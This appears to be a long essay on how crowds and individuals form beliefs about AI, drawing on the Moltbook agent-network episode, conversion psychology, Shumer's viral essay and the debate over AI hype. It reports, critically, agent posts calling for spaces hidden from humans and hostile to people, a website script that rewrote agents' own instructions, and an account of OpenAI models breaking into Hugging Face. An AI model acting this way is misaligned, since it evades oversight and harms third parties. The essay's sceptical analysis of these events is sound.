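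In her 2023 essay *Facts, Frames, and (Mis)Interpretations*, Starbird describes how a crowd can reason actively and still go wrong. She treats sensemaking as an exchange between evidence and frames. A frame is the story people use to decide what a piece of evidence means and what further evidence to look for. A video of workers moving boxes of ballots is evidence, and "they are stealing the election" is a frame. The video may be genuine while the frame is false, so checking the video alone won't correct the rumour. In her research on American elections, influential people often supplied the frame in advance, and their followers then looked for evidence to fit it. For AI, science fiction has for decades supplied a frame in which machines wake up, talk among themselves and turn on their makers.

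### Moltbook, from launch to "AI theater"

Matt Schlicht, an American technology entrepreneur, opened Moltbook on January 28, 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, quotes him as saying he "didn't write a single line of code" for it because AI wrote it all. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to its owner's messaging apps and lets it act on a schedule. Moltbook's instructions to agents suggested topics such as "agent life" and something they had helped their human with that day.

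The themes that later made headlines appeared within 30 hours of one another. Li dates the first post about consciousness to the evening of January 28 and the founding post of Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion, to the next evening. The first post hostile to humans followed about four hours later. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, one person's agent created the religion and built a website for it. Agents did not need to be persuaded of anything to join. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, pointed out that an agent became a prophet by running a script from the website, and that the script rewrote the agent's own instructions to say it had joined the congregation.

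People shared screenshots of these posts on X and Reddit. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shared one in which an agent called for private spaces where people couldn't watch. He called what was happening on the site "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". "Takeoff" means a rapid, self-sustaining rise in AI capability. On Saturday, January 31, Elon Musk quoted Karpathy and added "Just the very early stages of the singularity", The Daily Dot reported. The singularity is a hypothetical point after which humans can no longer control or understand AI progress.

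Retelling changed the story in the ways Allport and Postman described. A screenshot copies words exactly but leaves out their context. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* noted that a manifesto calling for human extinction had tens of thousands of upvotes but little discussion, and that another agent had mocked its "edgy teenage energy". A screenshot of the manifesto alone would omit the lack of discussion and the mockery. The Decoder's *Moltbook is a human-free Reddit clone* said the agents talked "without any human involvement", which levelled out the people who had created and configured them. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* sharpened Karpathy's "takeoff-adjacent" into "takeover".

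Some readers were frightened. Slashdot's *Moltbook, Reddit, and The Great AI-Bot Uprising That Wasn't* relays a Washington Post report about a Silicon Valley retiree who came across the story on Reddit, where another user had called one snippet "seriously freaky and concerning". Others reasoned as people do in an information cascade, setting aside their own doubts as the coverage grew. Cooperman (2026), in *Moltbook*, recalls first taking the site for a hoax, then deciding that so many people in technology "could not be so easily fooled".

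#### The doubts and the database

People were also checking the claims from the start. On January 30, Willison (2026) wrote enthusiastically about the site in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, but warned about security. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander described having his own agent join in. Its comments resembled the others on the site, which was useful evidence that agents could write such things. He also warned that a person might have initiated any particularly interesting post. After the first weekend, he reported in Astral Codex Ten that one agent had been recommending a private messaging app built by its own human user. By February 2, Tech Brew (2026) had pointed to large numbers of messages with identical wording, which looked more like spam or human nudging than like independent agents.

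The most concrete evidence came from Wiz, whose researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a key in its public code that opened the whole database. They contacted Schlicht at 21:48 UTC on January 31, and the last security hole was closed a little over three hours later. In the meantime, they read private messages and login credentials, and rewrote a live post to prove that anyone could. The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. According to The Daily Wire, Gal Nagli of Wiz had registered about 500,000 of the agents himself. Without his, the average would be about 59.

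Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio of agents to owners does show that the headline figure of 1.5 million agents was nearly meaningless, but owning an agent is different from writing its posts. One person could register 88 agents and let the model write all their posts. Most registered agents also never posted. Li found 55,932 authors by February 10, fewer than 4% of the total.

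Karpathy partly retreated. On February 2, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* that Karpathy had called the site "a dumpster fire" and urged people not to run such agents on their own computers. He also conceded that others had already put language models in a loop to talk to each other. These concessions concerned safety and novelty, and did not address who had written the posts that impressed him.

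In Starbird's terms, two editors put opposite frames on the same evidence when they ran one Associated Press article under different headlines. The Independent used *Security concerns and skepticism are bursting the bubble of Moltbook*. Fortune ran it on February 6 as *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, and the rest of its headline included the claim that the agents were plotting to overthrow humans.

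On the same day, MIT Technology Review published "Moltbook was peak AI theater" by Will Douglas Heaven. Art of the Prank's *Am I hallucinating?* reproduces the article's opening. Heaven argued that even the posts bots had written were "more puppetry than autonomy", because people set up and prompted the bots (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *On Moltbook*). Business Today (2026) quotes the magazine as reporting that the post Karpathy shared was fake, written by a person pretending to be a bot. "AI theater" became the standard summary of the episode.

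### What the timing of posts can show

Li, a management scholar at Tsinghua University, tried to measure how much of the agents' activity came from human prompting. OpenClaw agents have a "heartbeat", which means they wake every four hours or more, read the site and decide whether to post. But a person can prompt an agent at any moment, which should make the gaps between its posts less regular.

Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their average. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours scores about 0.1. One with gaps of 12 minutes, 18 minutes, 11 hours and 30 minutes scores above 1.5. Li classified agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9%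 fell in between.

Li then looked for the first agent to post on each of six viral themes. The site had gone offline after the security breach, and owners had to reconnect their agents when it reopened on February 3, so Li also compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Viral theme | Timing of the first agent to post it | Fall in the theme's share of content after the restart |
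|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold |
| "My human" | Could not be classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Could not be classified | 1.6-fold |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", which is a stronger claim than the data support. Li could classify only four of the six originators by timing. Since just 15.3% of classified agents looked autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous agent about 51% of the time, so the result could easily be chance. Li identified the originators by searching for keywords such as "awareness" and "existence", and the first agent to use a word may not have written the post that went viral. The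 declines after the restart are also ambiguous, because "my human", a phrase from the platform's own instructions, fell more sharply than three of the themes that Li attributes to people.

The cut-offs can also miss autonomous agents. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts unprompted with the same probability *q* each time. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *q*), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats. If it posts at half of them, it scores 0.71 and falls between the two groups. The shutdown distorts the scores even more. An agent with nine gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours scores 1.5 and is classed as human-influenced, even though it posted like clockwork apart from the shutdown. Li removes gaps shorter than a second but describes no adjustment for the shutdown. The method can also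 err in the other direction, because an owner can write a manifesto and have a script post it on schedule.

Li acknowledges that there was no set of posts of known authorship to test the method on, and that 82% of authors posted too rarely to classify. The main check was the restart. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which Li attributes to people returning first. But the share of active agents that looked autonomous also rose, from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. Li attributes this to scheduled agents returning first, which contradicts the first explanation. Li also describes a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the methods section are almost 68 hours apart.

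In the February 7 version of the paper, Li reported that timing agreed with independent evidence from content and ownership. In the February 12 version, which covered more than twice as many posts, Li found no association between timing and either one. Li deserves credit for correcting this within five days, but anyone who cited the first version had relied on agreement that the larger dataset did not show. The paper is reasonable evidence that people prompted many agents at irregular times, but it can't be used to determine what share of the posts people wrote.

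### A confession that nobody has confirmed

As the "theatre" account took hold, Peter Girnus posted on X that he had been one of the agents. Euronews (2026) described him as a product manager who had posed as Agent #847,291 and written a viral manifesto promising the end of the "age of humans". Complex reported that he claimed to have written the manifesto in 20 minutes, but linked it to the post Karpathy had shared, which was about private spaces for agents. Complex qualified its account with "if what Girnus claims is true".

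That proviso is needed because, as *Satirical Post About Owning 'Eleven Properties In The Metaverse'* (Schenk, 2026) found when fact-checking a different post, Girnus is a security researcher who regularly publishes tall tales in the voice of invented executives. He has posed as a vice-president at OpenAI and as "Director of National Sentiment Alignment" at a Canadian coffee chain. Schenk did not examine the Moltbook claim, and Girnus could have written a manifesto, since the site let people post as agents. But a habitual satirist would be quite likely to publish this confession whether or not it was true, so it is very weak evidence that he wrote one. The confession is as unverified as the screenshots it was supposed to expose, and like them it spread because it fitted what people had come to believe about Moltbook.

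### Whether the crowd erred or corrected itself

People quickly corrected the claims that outsiders could check. Alexander and others raised the right doubts within days. By the sixth day Wiz had published findings that the site's figures and its rule against human posters were worthless, and by the tenth a major magazine had published a sceptical verdict. The account also became more accurate in its details, because people added tests and data as well as opinions. This favours the sensemaking view over pure copying.

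The correction was slow, however. It took ten days, compared with about 14 hours for false rumours in Zubiaga's threads, and most people came across the story in its first hours. The correction also depended on luck and on a few specialists. If Schlicht had secured the database, no outsider could have counted the owners. The crowd mainly kept asking questions and passing on the answers, which matters but is a smaller role than Shibutani gave it.

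The crowd replaced one poorly supported story about who wrote the posts, "the agents are waking up", with another, "people wrote it all". Several viral screenshots were misleading or fabricated, and owners shaped what their agents posted, but Alexander's test suggests that agents could have produced much of the rest from their instructions and training data. Researchers still disagree about how to treat the material. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, present 122,438 posts as "autonomous agent communication". Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, caution that some of the content may come from people imitating agents.

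The sceptical verdict did not reach everyone or settle the question for good. In June, Hyde was still introducing readers of *Prophet bots* (2026) to agents that "seem to have created their own religion" and asking whether that was possible. Nobody surveyed the people who had seen the screenshots, so the number who believed them, or who later changed their minds, is unknown. Who wrote individual posts may also stay unknown, because OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines. The prompts that would show whether an agent acted on instructions are scattered among thousands of owners, who have no obligation to publish them.

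## The view that some people undergo a conversion

Some people undergo a conversion. They describe leaving a job, rethinking what they tell their children, or starting to warn everyone they know. Others raise their estimate of what AI can do but otherwise carry on as before. Most research on conversion concerns religion, often in small groups, so applying it to AI requires some care.

### Sudden and gradual change

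The philosopher and psychologist William James set out the classic account of conversion in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). Some of the people whose testimonies he collected had changed gradually as they built new habits, while others had changed within minutes, often after they gave up struggling. James thought the two kinds of change were more alike than they seemed. He suggested that before a sudden conversion, doubts and hopes had been developing for some time outside the person's awareness, and the apparent cause only completed the change. If so, someone who says that one screenshot changed their view of AI may have been uneasy about it for years.

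The psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca looked for sudden change outside religion as well. For *Quantum Change* (2001), they interviewed 55 people who had responded to a newspaper story about rapid personal transformation. Some described a flash of insight and others a mystical experience. When C'de Baca and Paula Wilbourne traced 30 of them about ten years later, most said the change had lasted. But people whose transformation had faded quickly had little reason to respond to the story, so these interviews can't show how often sudden changes last.

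Lewis Rambo's *Understanding Religious Conversion* (1993) divides the process into seven stages: context, crisis, quest, encounter, interaction, commitment and consequences. A programmer whose industry is cutting jobs (context) might watch an AI system do a week's work in an afternoon (crisis), read everything available about AI (quest) and meet people who campaign on the subject (encounter). Months of meetings (interaction) might lead to a public pledge (commitment) and a new career (consequences). Rambo did not think that everyone goes through the stages in that order. Smith and Stewart's *Becoming Believers* tested the theory by following five new members of a spiritualist group for 18 months. It found that the process had many parts and depended heavily on the setting.

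### Friends before beliefs

Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, studied a small group on the American West Coast that expected God to restore the world to the conditions of Eden by 1967. Snow and Phillips, in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, identify its members as early American followers of Sun Myung Moon, who founded the Unification Church. Lofland and Stark concluded that a full convert had to meet seven conditions:

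1. a lasting and acutely felt tension, such as a frustrated ambition or an unhappy marriage
2. a habit of looking to religion for solutions
3. an active search for a new religious answer
4. a turning point, such as a move, a lost job or a failure at college
5. an emotional bond with at least one member
6. few outside ties, or ties that no longer held them back
7. intensive contact with other members

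People usually formed bonds with members before they came to believe. The missionary who brought the group to America recalled that she already felt at one with the message's followers when she "could not agree with the message intellectually". Her first American recruit was Bertha. Bertha's friends Minnie Mae and Alice also joined, as did Alice's husband, Merwin, and his coworker Elmer. Lofland and Stark described the final step as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

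All 15 converts for whom Lofland and Stark had complete information fitted the model. That isn't an independent test, because they had built the model from the same group. Lofland later said he had never meant it for wider use, according to Breschel in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*.

Conversion in this sense is too slow to explain how millions of people change their minds in the first hours of a viral AI incident. The missionary gained five committed converts in two years, and the group gained 15 more by mid-1963. Nobody can form that kind of friendship in the few minutes it takes to read a post. Conversion better explains the beliefs of some of the people who write the posts, who may have spent months using AI systems among others doing the same.

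A post can still make a reader feel transformed, but the feeling may not last. *The Convert as a Social Type* (Snow and Machalek, 1983) describes two eighteenth-century preachers. George Whitefield preached and hoped for the best, while John Wesley, the principal founder of Methodism, organised his listeners into groups that supported one another. Late in life Whitefield admitted that Wesley had been wiser, and called his own followers "a rope of sand". A post like Coxon's reaches far more people than either man did, but unless its readers find a group to join, they lack the support that Wesley's listeners had.

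### How converts retell the past

Snow spent a year and a half observing Nichiren Shoshu, an American Buddhist movement. He and Machalek noticed that converts described their earlier lives as a mistake they had only recently understood. Snow and Machalek sum up this pattern with a phrase borrowed from other sociologists, "then I thought ... now I know". One 16-year-old said of her life before joining, "I was really a bum". A couple who had thought they were happily married now said that illusions had hidden them from each other.

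Snow and Machalek found that converts' accounts often contained exaggerations and even made-up events, though the converts did not intend to deceive anyone. Everyone reinterprets the past in light of the present, but converts do it more. Something a person wrote before the change is therefore much better evidence that they were a sceptic than a later statement such as "I used to be a sceptic", which is poor evidence.

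They listed three other marks of a convert. Converts explain almost everything by a single cause, refuse to compare their new outlook with anyone else's, and act as representatives of that outlook in every part of life. All three concern how people talk and reason, so a researcher could look for them in posts about AI.

### When Prophecy Fails

In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter argued that committed believers may become more fervent after events prove them wrong. They and several paid observers had secretly joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said that extraterrestrials sent her messages. Martin predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

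Neither the saucers nor the flood arrived. Early that morning Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the disaster. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then contacted newspapers and began actively recruiting. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. Someone who has sacrificed a career for a prophecy finds it painful to admit the mistake, and persuading others can ease the pain.

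The three psychologists expected this only under five conditions. The believer must hold the belief deeply, have taken steps for it that are hard to undo, and have the support of other believers. The prediction must also be specific enough for events to refute it, and the believer must recognise that events have refuted it.

#### Kelly's case against the book

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed papers of Festinger's to argue that the central story of *When Prophecy Fails* is false and that Festinger and his coauthors knew it. The group had recruited energetically before December 21. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had sent her prophecy to editors, and a UFO magazine printed it in September, although the book reports that apparently none of the recipients did. The researchers' notes describe "a vigorous attempt to sell" the message to visiting teenagers.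 The book also treats similar events differently. It includes a cemetery-plot salesman's visit in early December, when he heard over an hour of doctrine, in a period of little recruitment, but presents the hour and a half given to an airman on December 18 as evidence of growing effort.

The researchers also interfered. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and went outside, where he asked Laughead for help with his supposed doubts. Laughead gave a speech about why he could not let himself doubt. Riecken then returned and announced that his faith was restored. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer had gained entry by inventing a dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood. Martin took the story as independent confirmation of her prophecy.

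Kelly's evidence on recruitment and interference is strong, since much of it comes from the researchers themselves. It means the group can't be used as an example of what believers do when left alone. The evidence that the believers quickly lost their faith is weaker. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, which Kelly treats as recanting. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Both remarks could equally be attempts to rescue the prophecy by reinterpreting it, as dissonance theory predicts. Kelly also relies on the fact that Martin's later teachings don't mention the prophecy, but people can stop mentioning something embarrassing without rejecting it.

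The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly should have paid more attention to how the leaders' wider commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly had already argued that belief in UFOs was common in their circles and that only belief in Martin's specific prophecy counts. That is a fair standard for testing the book, but it doesn't explain why the failure did so little to weaken the wider belief.

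#### What survives of the claim

Studies of other groups offer little support for the idea that believers usually recruit harder after a prophecy fails. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden (1962) studied a Pentecostal group that went into fallout shelters to await a nuclear disaster. They reported that members came out after 42 days with their faith intact but didn't try to convert anyone. Kelly, however, cites the study as finding neither lasting conviction nor recruitment. Kelly also cites a study of a Baha'i group that lost members, conviction and enthusiasm when its prophecy failed.

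In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that earlier reviews overstated how many groups survive, because collapsed groups leave fewer people to study. In the case studies, the group most often ended. Groups that drew their prophecies from a widely accepted authority such as the Bible did better than those that relied on one person's revelations.

The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on Martin's group. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones (2026) point to thousands of experiments, including one in which Christians who accepted an article denying Jesus' divinity then believed in his divinity more firmly. In a large 2024 replication across many laboratories, participants who wrote an essay against their own views moved towards the essay's position, as expected. The theory also says this effect should be larger when participants are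 given a choice about writing the essay, but it was not, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. The Harmon-Joneses object that even participants in the "low choice" group felt fairly free to refuse.

Some believers keep believing for days or longer after a prediction fails, especially if they have given up a lot for the belief and are with other believers. There is no good evidence that failure generally strengthens belief. With AI, people are more likely to drop a missed date and keep their wider outlook, as Martin and the Laugheads kept believing in aliens. This can be reasonable, because if a forecaster expects dangerous AI by a certain year and it doesn't appear, that is strong evidence against the date but much weaker evidence against the danger. Many dramatic AI claims also can't fail the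 way Martin's did, because the people making them say only that something "could" happen.

### Matt Shumer's essay

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, posted "Something Big Is Happening" on X. In *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future*, Om Malik (2026) wrote that the post had over 75 million views within days, and doubted that many people had read all 5,000 words. Wikipedia's article *Something Big Is Happening* gives a later figure of over 80 million.

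*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), the shortened version of the essay that Fortune published, tells a personal turning-point story. Shumer writes that "it happened to me first". He writes that a couple of months earlier he had been guiding and correcting the AI, but now he describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and returns to find it finished and "usually perfect". He compares the moment to February 2020, just before Covid changed everyone's lives, and ends by asking readers to share the essay with someone they care about.

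Shumer's essay resembles the way Snow and Machalek's converts talked in some ways. He contrasts a mistaken past with a clear present and takes on the job of spreading the message. He writes that anyone who still thinks AI is "hitting a wall" has not used the current models, has an incentive to play them down, or is relying on experience from 2024. He doesn't allow for the possibility that someone has used the latest models carefully and disagrees. Unlike the converts, who refused to compare their outlook with anything else, Shumer opens with a comparison.

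Shumer was not a former sceptic, either, as he had spent six years building an AI company. Malik recalls that in 2024 Shumer promoted a model called Reflection 70B as the best open-source model in the world, then apologised for getting ahead of himself when independent researchers couldn't reproduce its results. Lofland and Stark write that a move from one worldview to another and a surge of concern among people who already accept the worldview are "very different events". Shumer's essay describes a surge of concern, so any conversion would have to happen among its readers.

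#### The claims and the critics

The essay mixes experience, measurements and forecasts. Its account of software has aged well, since by late 2026 AI models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The longer original, *Something Big Is Happening*, also cites METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, or grows roughly three- to eightfold each year. But METR's headline measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, so it is much better evidence of rapid progress than of work that needs "no corrections".

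Shumer's argument is weaker when he extends it from software to other jobs. He argues that AI can replace almost any kind of thinking, and supports this with one case, a law firm's managing partner who uses AI for hours a day, and a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. Shumer also writes that whatever AI "kind of" does today, it will almost certainly do near perfectly in six months, which is far more specific than a general trend can justify.

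Critics mostly attacked these extrapolations and the tone. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that the evidence is almost entirely personal and that laws, markets and slow-moving organisations will affect AI in ways they could not affect a virus. Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, checked the essay claim by claim and found almost nothing false, but thought it left out important context. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing*, accept that AI can do long, complex tasks quickly but reject the comparison with a deadly pandemic. Shumer later said, as they note, that he had not meant to frighten people, but his opening was predictably frightening.

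Shumer had spent months giving the models work and inspecting the results, so a large change of mind may have been justified. His readers had only his report, and he sells AI tools. For them, the sensible response was closer to his practical advice to pay for a good model and try it on real work.

### Geoffrey Hinton and Blake Lemoine

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023. He told The New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views.

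Hinton gave reasons that others could examine. Large language models had about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet held far more general knowledge than any one person. He inferred that their method of learning might be better than the brain's. Thousands of identical copies could also learn from different data and pool the results at once, which people can't do. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, was among those who rejected his conclusion about the danger. In 2024 Hinton said that his own estimate of the existential risk was above 50%, but that he lowered it to between 10% and 20% to allow for people who disagreed.

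Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told The Washington Post in June 2022 that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient. He relied heavily on LaMDA's descriptions of itself. But a model trained on human writing could easily generate descriptions of feelings whether or not it had any, so LaMDA's descriptions were little evidence either way. Lemoine, who was also a priest, said he based his opinion on his religious beliefs. Google suspended him, then fired him in July.

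When Nitasha Tiku, the Post's reporter, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like one, so it had given her the robot she wanted. He may have been right that LaMDA adapted its answers to the questioner, but the same explanation applies to the answers that had convinced him. Those answers should not have raised his confidence if a denial would not have lowered it.

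Hinton and Lemoine both changed their lives as well as their opinions, so both underwent a conversion in the broad sense. Hinton's case shows that a sudden conversion can still rest on arguments. Lemoine's shows that expertise and close contact with a system do not guarantee good evidence.

### A change of mind at Harvard

Individual stories can't show how often people in an audience change their minds. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after an event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience joined in.

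The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from 50% to 70%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median exaggerates the shift because people chose from broad ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so it jumps by 20 points if the middle person moves up one range.

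| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views the most. This would be expected from ordinary updating, because familiar arguments should have less effect, but also from persuasion by a confident speaker. People also became more confident in their answers, which Kestin and Soares take as a further sign of belief updating. But converts become more confident too, so this result fits either explanation.

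The audience was far from typical. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and only about half of the roughly 180 who came completed both surveys. Their median answer was already 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The second survey came just over an hour after the first, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a week. There was no control group. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have raised their answers because they had just heard the speaker and knew what he hoped to find. A better study would randomly assign people to this talk or another one and survey both groups again a month later.

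Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. It measures how strongly the answers suggest that people were more likely to move up than down. It doesn't measure how strongly the talk supports the claim that AI is dangerous.

### Telling conversion from updating

Many people who have changed their minds about AI would object to the religious comparison, because calling someone a convert can be a way to avoid their arguments. But even in research on religion, Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) describe a newer approach that treats conversion as "a gradual, rational process of active search". James insisted on judging religious experiences by their results, not their origins. Whether someone adopted a belief to please friends or reasoned carefully toward it doesn't settle whether the belief is true.

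The objection is right that the label "conversion" shouldn't be used as a rebuttal. The psychology of conversion can still be useful, so long as researchers apply it as readily to people who become convinced that AI is harmless or all hype as to those who become alarmed. They also need evidence of a conversion that doesn't depend on whether they agree with the person.

One such check is whether the change was in proportion to the evidence. Someone who goes from 5% to 90% after reading a single post has moved from odds of 1:19 to 9:1. They have treated the post as 171 times more likely if its claim is true than if it is false, and very few posts are that informative. A shift may also extend to claims the evidence doesn't support, as when evidence that AI can write software convinces someone that AI is conscious.

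Researchers can also test whether a person would change back by asking in advance what evidence would lower their estimate, then seeing what happens when it arrives. Hinton's willingness to allow for his critics is a good sign, while Lemoine's response to Tiku is a bad one. But holding to an estimate isn't always a failure, since someone with strong evidence should move only slightly in response to a weak objection.

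Another check is whether the person joined a group and made friends there before accepting its view of AI. If so, Lofland and Stark's account fits better than a sudden encounter with a good argument. This check is the least decisive because friends can supply good arguments too. It also requires messages or posts from before the change, since converts may sincerely remember the arguments coming first.

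## Whether dramatic AI claims are mostly news or mostly promotion

People can only change their minds in proportion to the evidence if they know how good it is, and with AI they disagree sharply about that. Some think viral AI incidents bring the public real news, usually late, so a large reaction is overdue. Others think the drama is mostly promotion, because AI companies profit when their products impress or frighten people.

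### The view that the news is real and late

AI companies' staff see new models first, so what looks like sudden public panic over an incident may be people's reaction to learning what insiders already knew.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued against the promotion view in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Bluesky users had told the columnist that the story was "basically a marketing pitch". The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, called that ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had attacked one of its own partners, and the company had taken several days to notice. The columnist conceded that OpenAI might gain something by presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted that this could outweigh the risk of a model nobody can control. The column describes "it's just marketing" as one of several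 arguments that invite people to stop thinking about AI.

Nate Soares has complained that some of the news hardly reaches the public. *AI 170 lack of executive order* quotes him asking why the mainstream media weren't writing sensational stories about AI solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. One person answered that the public doesn't like mathematics. Another answered that most people can't judge the results and see only AI companies promoting them, which the companies "would clearly do for marketing purposes" whether or not the results deserved it. By the second answer, a company's enthusiasm is almost no evidence that a result deserves attention, because its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1.

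In September, *AI 185 preference cascade* took the view further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that the company could make its models better at mathematics but was choosing not to focus on it, so the progress the public sees would be well short of what is possible. Outsiders can check the mathematics a company publishes, but not its account of what it has chosen not to do.

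### The view that awe and fear both sell

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. LeCun (2023) defined it as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology" and feeds on hype from the technology's promoters. The word is aimed more at critics than at companies. A critic who warns that an AI system will wipe out half of all jobs accepts the seller's account of its power and disagrees only about whether that power is welcome. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which introduces an interview with Vinsel, applies the idea to the sellers, whose business may benefit from predictions of ruin.

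Others have since made the charge against companies directly. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself had imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic published claims about an unreleased model to build excitement before selling shares.

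Gebru and Bender (2026), in *Don’t be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, a column for MIT Technology Review, applied this view to a series of incidents. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Their examples include Anthropic's claim that its Claude Mythos model found software flaws better than most security experts, the Hugging Face intrusion, mathematical results from two companies, and Coxon's resignation. They argue that phrases such as "superintelligence" and "rogue model" make a product look powerful while shifting responsibility for its behaviour away from the company that built it. According to InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the column, they cite security experts who blamed the intrusion on OpenAI's negligence and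 failure to follow basic precautions.

The two columns disagree less about the intrusion than they seem to. Platformer also holds OpenAI responsible, and points out that a company can be at fault for a model it doesn't fully control. Negligence explains why nothing stopped the models, but not how they found and exploited a previously unknown flaw, as OpenAI said they did.

#### The Leiden Declaration

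In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on June 2, a working group of mathematicians had already warned policymakers that the technology industry has "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what its products can do, and advised them to consult experts instead of relying on press releases. The declaration has 16 authors from 15 universities (Leiden University, *Leiden Declaration*). More than 2,100 mathematicians had signed it by June 11 (Harris, *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, 2026), and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

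The declaration objects to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts "on market timelines", often without a research paper, before other mathematicians can evaluate them. It does not accuse companies of publishing false theorems, but it argues that such announcements tend to exaggerate the software's role and undervalue earlier human work, and that they misleadingly treat particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning. Jim Portegies, who led the project, told Cursor in *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration* that companies like to suggest that a model that can solve mathematical problems "can solve everything".

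The delay between announcing a result and publishing the methods behind it was a real problem. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports that Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems, but took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal. However, the declaration is partly a defence of mathematicians' autonomy and jobs, so its signatories have a reason to think the threat from AI is overrated.

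### Five claims in one announcement

Dramatic AI claims should hold up when independent experts examine them if they are mostly news, and shrink if they are mostly promotion. Mathematics is a good field for testing this because experts can settle whether a proof is right. OpenAI or its staff made all four announcements below, so the commercial motive was roughly the same each time.

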